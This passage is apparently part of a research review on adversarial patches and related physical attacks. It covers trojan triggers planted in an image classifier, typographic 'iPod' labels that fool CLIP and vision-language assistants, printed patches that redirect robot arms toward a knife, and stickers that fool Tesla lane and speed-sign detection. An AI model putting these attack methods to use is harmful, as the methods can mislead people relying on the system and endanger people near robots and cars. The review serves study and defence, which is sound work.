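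The link between traffic lights and flies seems to depend on a bee being in the image. When Casper and colleagues generated pictures to maximize the "fly" score without starting from a bee, they found little in them that resembled a traffic light. A bee may already supply most of the evidence for an insect, so the traffic light only has to change which of two insect labels scores higher.

### A baseball and a whale

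Researchers can also get ideas for natural patches by looking inside the network. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They passed a million training photographs through InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded the activations at one random location in each as a list of numbers. A program arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together, and divided the map into squares. For each square, it averaged the activations and generated a picture that would produce roughly that average. Together, the pictures form an atlas of what the network commonly detects.

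Carter and colleagues linked the atlas to labels by using a method similar to Grad-CAM to estimate how much each set of activations contributed to a label's score. They could then compare two labels and see which parts of the atlas favoured one over the other.

For "great white shark", the atlas in Carter (2019) showed water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something that looked like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same features for a ball's red stitching as for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

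Carter and colleagues tested such pairs more widely than Casper's group had tested the bee. They tried ten patches for each pair on 1,000 training photographs, and the patches produced the intended label about 40% of the time. This rose to about half the time when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also compared each patch with a square of random noise, because covering part of a whale with any square could change its label.

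Not every comparison led to a working patch. For example, adding noodles to a frying pan was less effective at making the network call it a wok. The group also chose the examples by hand and tested only one network, and they noted that computed patches work far more reliably.

### Searching through natural photographs

Both methods need a person to guess which object to paste. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated this step in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program, SNAFUE, first makes ten patches with a generator and records the activations each produces in the second-to-last layer of the attacked network, a ResNet18. It then searches 265,457 natural images for the 300 with the most similar activations, leaving out any for which the network ranks the target label in its top ten. Finally, it pastes each of the 300 into photographs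 at random positions and keeps the ten that raise the target label's probability most.

SNAFUE found working patches for all nine pairs of labels in the earlier copy/paste studies the group knew of. For a broader test, the group paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels with the five labels the network most often confused it with. This produced 50,000 natural patches, and 6.9% of them succeeded on at least half of the photographs.

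The control patches came from the centres of photographs of the target class and were screened in the same way. Of these, 10.4% succeeded at least half the time, so pieces of the target object were more effective than the unexpected objects SNAFUE found, though not by a huge margin. But the patches covered about 15% of the picture, and the network already tended to confuse the original and target labels. Some successes may have come from hiding the original object, an effect this control can't measure.

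The method mostly failed with unrelated labels. The group tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, although 54% worked on at least one photograph.

Among the patches that worked, one showing a cat made the network label an envelope "carton", and one showing a young child made it label a tandem bicycle "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attributed these errors to biases in the training photographs. They thought other errors, such as treating black-and-white birds as evidence for a killer whale, came from the way the network represents images.

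Even a consistent set of patches can be hard to interpret. The patches that changed one breed of dog, "redbone", to another, "vizsla", variously showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Each of these appeared in several patches, so comparing them didn't show which one mattered. The traffic light poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because it has a dark casing as well as coloured circles. A grey traffic light, or coloured circles without the casing, would be a better test of which feature matters.

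### Finding flaws that researchers planted

Nobody has a list of an ordinary network's odd associations, so it is hard to know how many these tools miss. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted associations, called trojans, in a ResNet50. They gave the network extra training in which a few images contained a trigger and had the wrong label.

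They planted 12 trojans of three types:

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the example worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | Smiley face → "bullfrog" | 95.8% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 100% |
| An object already in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | 30.8% |

The study then tested whether nine tools, including ordinary adversarial patches, generator patches and SNAFUE, could reconstruct the triggers from the network alone. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its pictures for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The generator patches and SNAFUE were among the best, but no tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers.

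Real flaws would probably be harder to find than planted trojans, which are usually strong associations. An engineer looking for an unknown flaw also doesn't have eight options to choose from. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to SNAFUE's collection of natural images, it ranked only two of them among its top ten. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a network has no strange associations.

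Heat maps of important pixels did poorly too, even on images that contained the trigger. Of 16 methods, only one consistently located a patch trigger better than a simple edge detector. That method covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported a new record on the benchmark but concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult.

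### Texture, local parts and shape

The coloured circles and baseball stitching are small details, and the toaster sticker works without a toaster's overall outline. Patches therefore seem to fit a broader 2019 claim that convolutional networks recognise objects more by texture and local parts than by shape.

One source of the claim is an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Geirhos's group used style transfer, a method that redraws one picture with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images in which the two cues disagreed. An image might have the shape of an aeroplane and the texture of a clock. They counted how often a network named the shape (nₛ) and how often it named the texture (nₜ), and ignored all other answers:

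shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

People mostly chose the shape. ResNet-50 typically chose the texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

Also in 2019, Brendel and Bethge built a classifier that could not use overall shape. Their "bag-of-local-features" network scores each small square of an image separately and averages the scores, ignoring where the squares are. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among its top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet test images. This shows that local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary network uses only local evidence.

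One weakness of the cue-conflict test is that style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pointed out that this favours texture in a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. If the shape activates 10 of the 49 cells in the final grid and the texture activates all 49 equally strongly, the average for the texture is almost five times as high. *Visual Anagrams* tested this by removing the texture from the background. The shape bias of ordinary networks rose about as much as it does after training on restyled images, even though the networks had not changed.

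The ratio also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. As Kim and colleagues note, a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%. Many of the images were hard to recognise. With all the ImageNet labels available, convolutional networks named the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. People also often disagreed about the textures.

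### Removing one cue at a time

A network may follow texture when texture and shape disagree but still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues tested this by removing one cue at a time and measuring how much of its original accuracy a network kept. They removed texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving most edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces.

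Burgert and colleagues found that a conventionally trained ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they removed texture from the images. It kept 83% when they cut each image into nine large pieces and shuffled them, but only 28% with 36 small pieces. People kept 76% with the small pieces. The researchers concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, rather than texture. A ResNet50 trained with a modern recipe was less dependent on local shape and kept 62% of its accuracy with the small pieces.

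But a larger drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a network relies more on the missing cue. The transformation may simply have done more damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, and proposed a common scale for the damage:

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

J measures how far apart the categories are compared with the spread within each one, using a fixed set of image measurements that doesn't depend on the tested network. If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25. The experiment compared blurring images to remove texture with warping them to disrupt shape, at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

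The matching may not be the main reason for the different result. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, because shuffling creates artificial edges and can mix the object with its background. In a pilot test before any matching, with one setting for each transformation, four of the five networks lost more accuracy to blurring. The result also depends on the image measurements used to calculate J.

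Researchers therefore still disagree about texture, including what counts as texture and how to remove it. There is stronger evidence that local detail matters more than overall arrangement. ResNet50 kept most of its accuracy when its images were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, which would be surprising if it depended on an object's complete outline.

### Enough to change a label, but not always needed

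A successful patch shows that adding a feature is enough to change a label, at least in the kinds of scene that researchers tested. Whether the network normally relies on that feature is a separate question. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network calculates

score for "fly" = 2 × wings + 3 × coloured circles

and that ordinary photographs of flies contain wings but no coloured circles. Pasting in a traffic light adds 3 to the score, more than the wings contribute. But the network never uses the circles to recognise a real fly, so removing its ability to detect them would leave its accuracy on flies unchanged.

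After Casper and colleagues planted a trojan in their network, a smiley face made it answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Photographs of bullfrogs don't normally contain smiley faces, so the network must recognise real bullfrogs by something else. Similarly, the toaster sticker shows that its pattern is enough to produce the label "toaster", but not that the network uses the pattern to recognise real toasters.

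Some of these associations may also affect how the network classifies ordinary photographs. If the training photographs of cartons often included cats, the network might use cats as evidence for cartons in any photograph that contains both. Pasting a cat onto an envelope can suggest this, but to confirm it, researchers would have to remove the cats from real photographs of cartons, fill the gaps with plausible background, and check whether the network still recognised the cartons.

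## Do models that read text and steer robots fail in the same way?

Researchers had to search for the odd associations in ImageNet classifiers, such as the one between traffic lights and flies. An easier one to guess occurs in models that learn from pictures paired with text. These models can read, so a written word can count as evidence for the thing it names. Some of them now also control robots, where an error changes what a machine does as well as what it reports.

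### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training made the two lists similar when the caption belonged to the image. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of an apple". CLIP then chooses the caption whose list is most similar to the image's.

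In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found many "multimodal neurons" in CLIP's image network, which are individual units that respond to one subject in several forms. According to OpenAI's summary, one responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and the researchers used this link to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

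In the researchers' best-known example, CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple correctly until they taped on a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. CLIP then classified it as an iPod with near certainty, as Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter. The researchers called this a typographic attack.

The paper label works much like the toaster sticker, since both add strong evidence for a wrong class while leaving the object in view. Brown and colleagues needed access to several networks and many rounds of optimisation to find their pattern, but a typographic attack needs only pen and paper. The feature it exploits is also easy to understand, because a person can read the word, predict the error and see why a model trained on captioned images from the internet would learn to connect written words with objects.

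Reading also helps CLIP. Stanislav Fort, whose experiments Shah summarised, added a handwritten label naming the correct class to every CIFAR-10 test image, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. However, faint pixel changes still fooled CLIP when the correct label was visible, so learning to read had added a new weakness without removing this older one. Adding a fresh copy of the label restored the right answer, but another round of pixel changes made CLIP wrong again.

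*Dyslexify* (2025) traced the new weakness to certain attention heads in the second half of the image network's layers. These heads pass information about written text to the summary of the image that CLIP compares with captions. Switching them off improved performance on images with misleading words by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%. This suggests that CLIP uses partly separate components to read words and recognise objects.

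### Does CLIP know that it is an apple?

Shah objected to saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. The test let CLIP choose only among single class names, and none of them describes an apple with a piece of paper stuck to it.

The choice of captions can greatly change the result. Suppose the image's match scores are 20 for "apple" and 25 for "iPod", so that softmax gives "iPod" a probability of 99.3%. If we add a third caption, "an apple with a piece of paper saying iPod", and it scores 28, the new caption gets about 95% and "iPod" falls below 5%, although neither the picture nor the network has changed.

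In reply, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed Shah to demonstrations in which better captions significantly reduced the error. Shah concluded that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it, but gave no error rates.

The demonstrations support part of this conclusion. The longer caption can win only if the image's list of numbers still contains evidence of the apple, so the written word doesn't remove that evidence. But the longer caption contains both "apple" and "iPod", and CLIP might score it higher only because both words match something in the picture. A stricter test would also offer "an iPod with a piece of paper saying apple". If CLIP scored the two captions about the same, it would have detected both things but not which was the object and which was the writing. Better captions also help only if the system's designer thinks to include them. A fruit sorter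 that offers CLIP only product names would still report an iPod.

### Assistants that answer in sentences

Current multimodal assistants answer questions about images in free text, so they could mention both the apple and the note. But misleading words still affect many of them. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites SCAM, a benchmark that tested 99 vision-language models on real scenes with handwritten words. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points.

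Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, on 600 pairs of images and questions. Their average accuracy fell from 88.92% on the clean images to 57.08% after misleading text was added.

The damage depends heavily on the images, though. In a second test, the group used 1,810 pairs from two of the same three collections and replaced the misleading words with irrelevant ones. This raised Qwen's accuracy by only 8.40 points and LLaVA's by 6.02, but those gains brought both models close to their scores on clean images, so the attack must have done much less harm in this test.

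The attack's success also depends on whether the word is physically in the scene or added to the image by software. On a dataset with both kinds of attack, one version of CLIP was right 42.9% of the time when software had added the word and 66.3% of the time when the word was physically present. Digital tests can therefore exaggerate the danger, as they did for some early printed attacks.

Lu, Yin and Huang found that the attacks also caused errors in InternVL3.5-8B and in GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. None of these four models is among the strongest assistants of late 2026, so the results don't show how often those assistants make the same mistake.

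The experiments show that these models respond more to the meaning of the misleading text than to its appearance. When the group blurred, rotated or shrank the text, reduced its contrast or changed its font, average accuracy rose only from 57.08% to 64.64%. When they changed or removed its meaning, accuracy rose to 86.57%. An optimised patch can be far more fragile than misleading text, as Gu and colleagues' one-tile patches were.

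The text also has to be relevant to the question. If a user asks what colour a cloth is, the name of a colour can mislead the model, but an unrelated word has little effect, even if it fits the picture. The error resembles a person trusting a false label.

### A household robot that reads labels

Iranmanesh and Liu tested whether such an error could make a robot fetch the wrong object. In simulated furnished homes, the robot had to find an object, pick it up and put it somewhere else. They expected its original object detector to ignore written words, so they added CLIP, whose result could override the detector's when CLIP found a strong enough match. They then put stickers with the target object's name around the rooms.

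The robot often failed without any stickers, so the group counted only the 59 episodes, out of 1,199, in which they could separate the effect of the stickers from the robot's ordinary failures. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of those episodes. Sometimes the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The false label also entered the robot's stored map of the room and kept misleading the robot after the sticker was out of view.

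The researchers added the vulnerable part themselves, so the result applies to robots built around CLIP or something like it. It gives little evidence of how common such robots are. Iranmanesh and Liu cite CHAI, an attack that optimised both the wording and the appearance of signs. CHAI had success rates above 87% in experiments on real robots that navigate by interpreting what they see.

### From a camera image to a movement

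A vision-language-action model has no separate detector or map. It turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, describe the steps in OpenVLA, a widely used open model:

1. A vision network turns the camera image into a set of features.
2. A projector converts these features into the form in which a language model represents words.
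3. The language model combines them with the instruction.
4. An "action head" turns the result into a movement command, such as seven numbers that control the arm and gripper.

The robot moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. A patch in view changes the features in the first step, and attention can spread that change well beyond the patch. Researchers measure whether the robot completes its task, since there is no label to check. A disruptive attack succeeds if the robot fails, while a redirecting attack succeeds only if the robot completes a different task that the attacker has chosen.

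Some of these models write out a plan before they move, which gives an attacker another target. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the plan matters in GraspVLA, whose plans consist of a box around the target object and a position for the gripper. They kept the plan for one task but swapped in the instruction for another. The robot completed the task in the plan 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. A patch that changes the plan can therefore override what the user asked for. In the other two models they tested, the plan and the instruction had roughly equal influence.

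### Printed patches and real robot arms

Three studies from 2026 tested printed patches on real robot arms. Huang and colleagues tried to make GraspVLA pick up a knife when the user had asked for a carrot. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make another model, GR00T, pick up a watch instead of a toy bee. Both attacks were white-box.

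In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) aimed only to make OpenVLA fail. They assumed an attacker who could use some of the model's internal information but saw only the beginning of the robot's movements.

| Study and setting | Attacker's aim | Trials in which this happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, putting a bottle into a pot | Task fails | 44 of 50 (14 of 50 without a patch) |
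| Wang and colleagues, moving a toy tiger | Task fails | 46 of 50 (21 of 50 without a patch) |
| Huang and colleagues, uncovered patch | Robot picks up the knife | 5 of 15 |
| Huang and colleagues, objects on top of the patch | Robot picks up the knife | 19 of 50 |
| Huang and colleagues, objects on top of a disguised patch | Robot picks up the knife | 17 of 50 |
| Ye and colleagues, earlier method | Robot picks up the watch | 4 of 15 |
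| Ye and colleagues, new method | Robot picks up the watch | 8 of 15 |

Redirecting a robot to a different task is harder than disrupting it, because the patch has to keep steering the robot until that task is finished. In the 15 trials with an uncovered patch, GraspVLA's plan changed at least once in 13, but the robot picked up the knife in only 5. In simulation, the same method succeeded against GraspVLA 75.84% of the time.

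Ye and colleagues thought that earlier methods lose control of the robot because they rely on recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task. A patch changes the robot's path, so the robot soon reaches positions that aren't in the recordings. Their method runs the robot with the current patch and improves the patch for the positions the robot reaches.

The real arm succeeded at its normal task in all 15 trials without a patch, so the patch clearly had an effect. The difference between the two methods is much less certain. If both patches were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 8 against 4 about one time in four (Fisher's exact test), and the trials covered only one pair of tasks. In simulation, the new method raised the average success rate of patches across five models from 46.2% to 50.6% in new layouts, but it did worse on two of the five.

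The trials by Wang and colleagues are larger, but they did not compare the optimised patch with a random pattern of the same size. A strange square in the workspace may confuse a robot whatever is printed on it. Wu, Guo and colleagues measured this effect for OpenVLA in simulation in *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026). The model completed 54.2% of its tasks without a patch, 24.2% with a random one and 0.8% with an optimised one. Some of the failures on the real arm may therefore not have been caused by the optimised pattern.

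### Patches made on a different model

Evidence that a patch can work on a robot model its maker has no access to comes mainly from simulation. In November 2026, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, made patches on a model called FastWAM and tested them unchanged on four others. FastWAM and two of the others are world action models, the kind that *TAPDreamer* attacked. The table shows how often each model completed its task in 400 simulated trials per condition, using one of the group's two patches:

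| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (white-box) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 50.00% |
| π₀ | 93.00% | 76.25% | 26.00% |

On all four unfamiliar models, the optimised patch did far more damage than the random one, so covering part of the scene can't explain most of the effect.

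The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. The results in the table are for patches placed beneath an object that the robot had to handle. When the same patch lay elsewhere on the tabletop, every model still succeeded at least 50% of the time, and usually more than 70%. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch beneath the second one. The robots then completed only 7 of 300 tasks, but in 265 of the 293 failures they handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore choose which object the robot mishandles, though not what it does instead. Liu and colleagues report that printed copies also disrupted a real robot.

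Lu, Yu and colleagues had earlier transferred patches from OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version trained on several groups of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75% when they made the patch on a model trained in the same simulator, but only to 40.25% when they used a model trained on recordings of real robots. They call the second setting "physical", but this seems to describe the training data, since both results come from a simulated benchmark. The difference suggests that a patch transfers better when the two models have learned from similar data.

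Redirection transfers much less well, even between closely related models. When Huang and colleagues moved patches between two versions of the same model, the success rate fell from 48.05% to 18.39% for one model and from 33.10% to 9.20% for another. Ye and colleagues' patches succeeded at most 12.0% of the time on a variant of the model they had attacked. Rewording the user's instruction reduced the success rate of one of their attacks from 72.8% to 19.6%, with the model and patch unchanged. All of these tests were in simulation.

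### After the patch is gone

A classifier that mislabels one picture can still get the next one right, but a robot that makes a mistake may already have moved its arm to the wrong place. Wu, Guo and colleagues tested how well simulated robots controlled by OpenVLA-OFT recover from a digital patch at a fixed place in the camera images. They removed the patch about two seconds after it began to affect the robot's movements, then let the robot continue for the rest of its normal time.

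On a set of long tasks, the robot succeeded in only 36.2% of 69 episodes after the optimised patch, compared with 95.7% after a random patch and 100% with no patch. The optimised patch causes larger errors than a random one, so the group also disturbed the robot's movements directly, with errors of the same size as those from the optimised patch. The robot recovered in 89.9% of episodes when these errors pointed in random directions and in 87.0% when they all pointed the same way. Neither the size of the errors nor their consistent direction explains the poor recovery after the optimised patch, and the group did not identify the cause.

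The optimised patch did not cause irreversible damage in these simulations. No object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of time. With a longer time limit, the robot might have recovered more often.

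## Do stickers on road signs fool cars on sale?

The stop-sign stickers of 2017 fooled classifiers that received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car must also find the sign in a wide, moving view before labeling it, and then display the label or act on it. Researchers who tested these extra steps found that hiding a real sign from a car is usually much harder than fooling it with a fake one.

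### Finding the sign in the whole view

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* applied two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, to the photographs and videos from the sticker experiments. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

The paper gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool. The classifiers were given closely cropped and resized pictures, in which a distant sign looks much like a near one. A detector's boxes seldom fit an object exactly, so a pattern on the sign keeps shifting within the box. The classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each of YOLO's predictions used at least 64 by 64. But the stickers had been designed for two small classifiers, so their failure didn't show that a pattern designed for a detector would fail too.

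Two months later, three of the same four researchers made a stop sign that fooled a detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, searched for a pattern to lower Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score, averaged over frames from 12 videos. A faint change could fool the detector on a single image, but a pattern that kept working as the camera approached had to alter the sign drastically. They printed three patterns and stuck them to a real sign. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The most extreme one hid the sign from the detector in a video taken from a passing car, although poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

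Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their sticker method, RP2, to the detector YOLO v2. This detector proposes 1,805 boxes for each picture, and the attack pushed down the highest stop-sign probability in any of them. Early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the group placed and rotated it at random during optimisation. They then filmed printed versions from 30 feet away until the sign left the view. The table shows how many frames contained no detected stop sign:

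| Alteration and place | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Poster over the whole sign, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Two stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Two stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The paper doesn't report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign, so the attack may not have caused all of these misses. But *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN with printed signs, using changes that people would probably notice. By 2018 there was good evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector.

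Some later work still attacks only classifiers, which label signs without having to find them. Ji and colleagues designed edge patches in 2025 that fooled such networks up to 90% of the time.

Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers that YOLO v2 reported as stop signs. With several copies on a wall or cupboard, the detector reported false signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The group expected cars to take a majority vote over frames. Under that rule, an attack that hides a real sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of frames succeeds, while one that produces a false sign in 25% fails. Later tests on cars suggested that the first attack is more likely to fail and the second more likely to succeed.

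### Two demonstrations on Teslas

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on the lane detection of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The team had gained full control of the car's Autopilot computer, which let them feed altered images to the network and read its output. An attacker would not need this control to use the finished stickers.

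The team first tried to hide a lane line. Patches around the line made it disappear from the car's display, but even the smallest change that worked seemed conspicuous enough for a driver to notice. Creating a false lane took only a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. The car, which was steering itself, treated them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The team suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lane lines. Such training would help it recognise a worn line from a few fragments, but could also make it mistake a few stickers for a line.

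In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because the driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes at any time. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post.

In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee described making a 2016 Tesla Model X misread a speed limit sign. Four stickers, which the researchers had designed to fool their own classifier, made the car's camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers then reduced the stickers to a single strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3, and the car still displayed 85. The tape was not an optimised patch, and its effect is easy to understand because it makes a 3 look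 more like an 8.

When the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever after the misreading, the car set its target speed to 85 mph and began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review reported that both Tesla models tested sped up by 50 mph, but that figure is the difference between the real speed limit and the misread one. McAfee said the driver braked well before reaching 85, and Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, noted that the test stopped at 50 mph.

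The attack worked on the EyeQ3, a Mobileye camera chip that Tesla installed from September 2014 to October 2016. Audi, Mazda and Nissan also used the chip, but Stumpf knew of no similar tests on their cars. McAfee tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and could not fool it, though the testing was very limited.

Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would fool a person too. McAfee said that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it. Both claims could be true, because a person who overlooks the tape might read either number. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem on that generation of hardware. McAfee did not consider the issue a serious risk to motorists, according to Fortune (2020).

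### Thirty tests on four cars

Both demonstrations used cars from one manufacturer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from different brands. They list five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used.

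The researchers tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars without access to their software. They chose RP2 and two later published methods, SIB and FTE, all of which had already transferred between research models. None had public code, so the group rebuilt them. In the original white-box settings, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in its paper. The rebuilt SIB did better than the original, and the rebuilt FTE did about as well as the original, so poor copies are unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

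The group computed each pattern on two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both. Testing six patterns on each of these five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations. For each combination, the researchers drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

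| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Does the car remember signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful patterns were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5. Each hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs, while the other 28 combinations never succeeded. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

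Cars on sale are not always harder to fool than research models. RP2 had a transfer rate of 18.9% in the original work, yet one version fooled Car 2 every time. Still, success on one car is weak evidence of success on another. FTE's original paper reported fooling an unnamed production car, but FTE failed on all four cars here.

The two averages also measure different things, because the original papers mostly counted video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign. Three runs are also too few to give a precise success rate, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. The group estimated that its results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all the cars sold by five brands, although the group tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

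### A sign the car remembers

Wang and colleagues found that some cars store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, which may explain the low success rate. They called this spatial memorisation. In their tests, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded in every run as if the sign were still there, whereas ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

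A hiding attack against such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the car report a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect something as it approaches. If an attack hides a real sign with 90% probability at each chance, it hides the sign for the whole approach with probability

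0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

If a false sign has only a 10% probability of detection at each chance, the probability that the car detects it at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The false sign is therefore almost twice as likely to succeed, even though it is much less effective at any given moment.

The group's own metrics use the same reasoning. If fᵢ is the attack's success rate at chance i, and there are m chances, then

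hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

The car gets m = d/(vt) chances to detect the sign, where d is the distance over which it can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If d is 30 metres and t is one second, a car at 30 mph gets about two chances, while a car at 5 mph gets about 13. The slow speed in the car park therefore probably made hiding the sign harder than on a road, and the 6.67% may be too low for normal driving.

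Wang and colleagues applied these metrics to printed stop signs that they had filmed outdoors and tested on research detectors. They assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph and averaged over values of t up to one second. In white-box tests, the estimated success of the hiding attacks fell sharply:

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success per approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
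| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

On six detectors that the attacks had not used, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. SIB also has an appearing version. In the white-box test, it worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its estimated success per approach was 87.6%. On unfamiliar detectors, that estimate was 64.2%.

The estimates depend heavily on t, which the researchers could not measure precisely. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives 15% if the car needs one second to store a sign, but 2% if it needs half a second.

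### Are the chances really independent?

Multiplying the success rates assumes that success at one moment doesn't make success at the next more likely. But the print, lighting and detector stay the same throughout the approach, so the outcomes are probably related. In the extreme case, an attack works either at every moment of a drive or at none. The hiding attack in the example would then succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%, and the false sign 10% instead of 65%.

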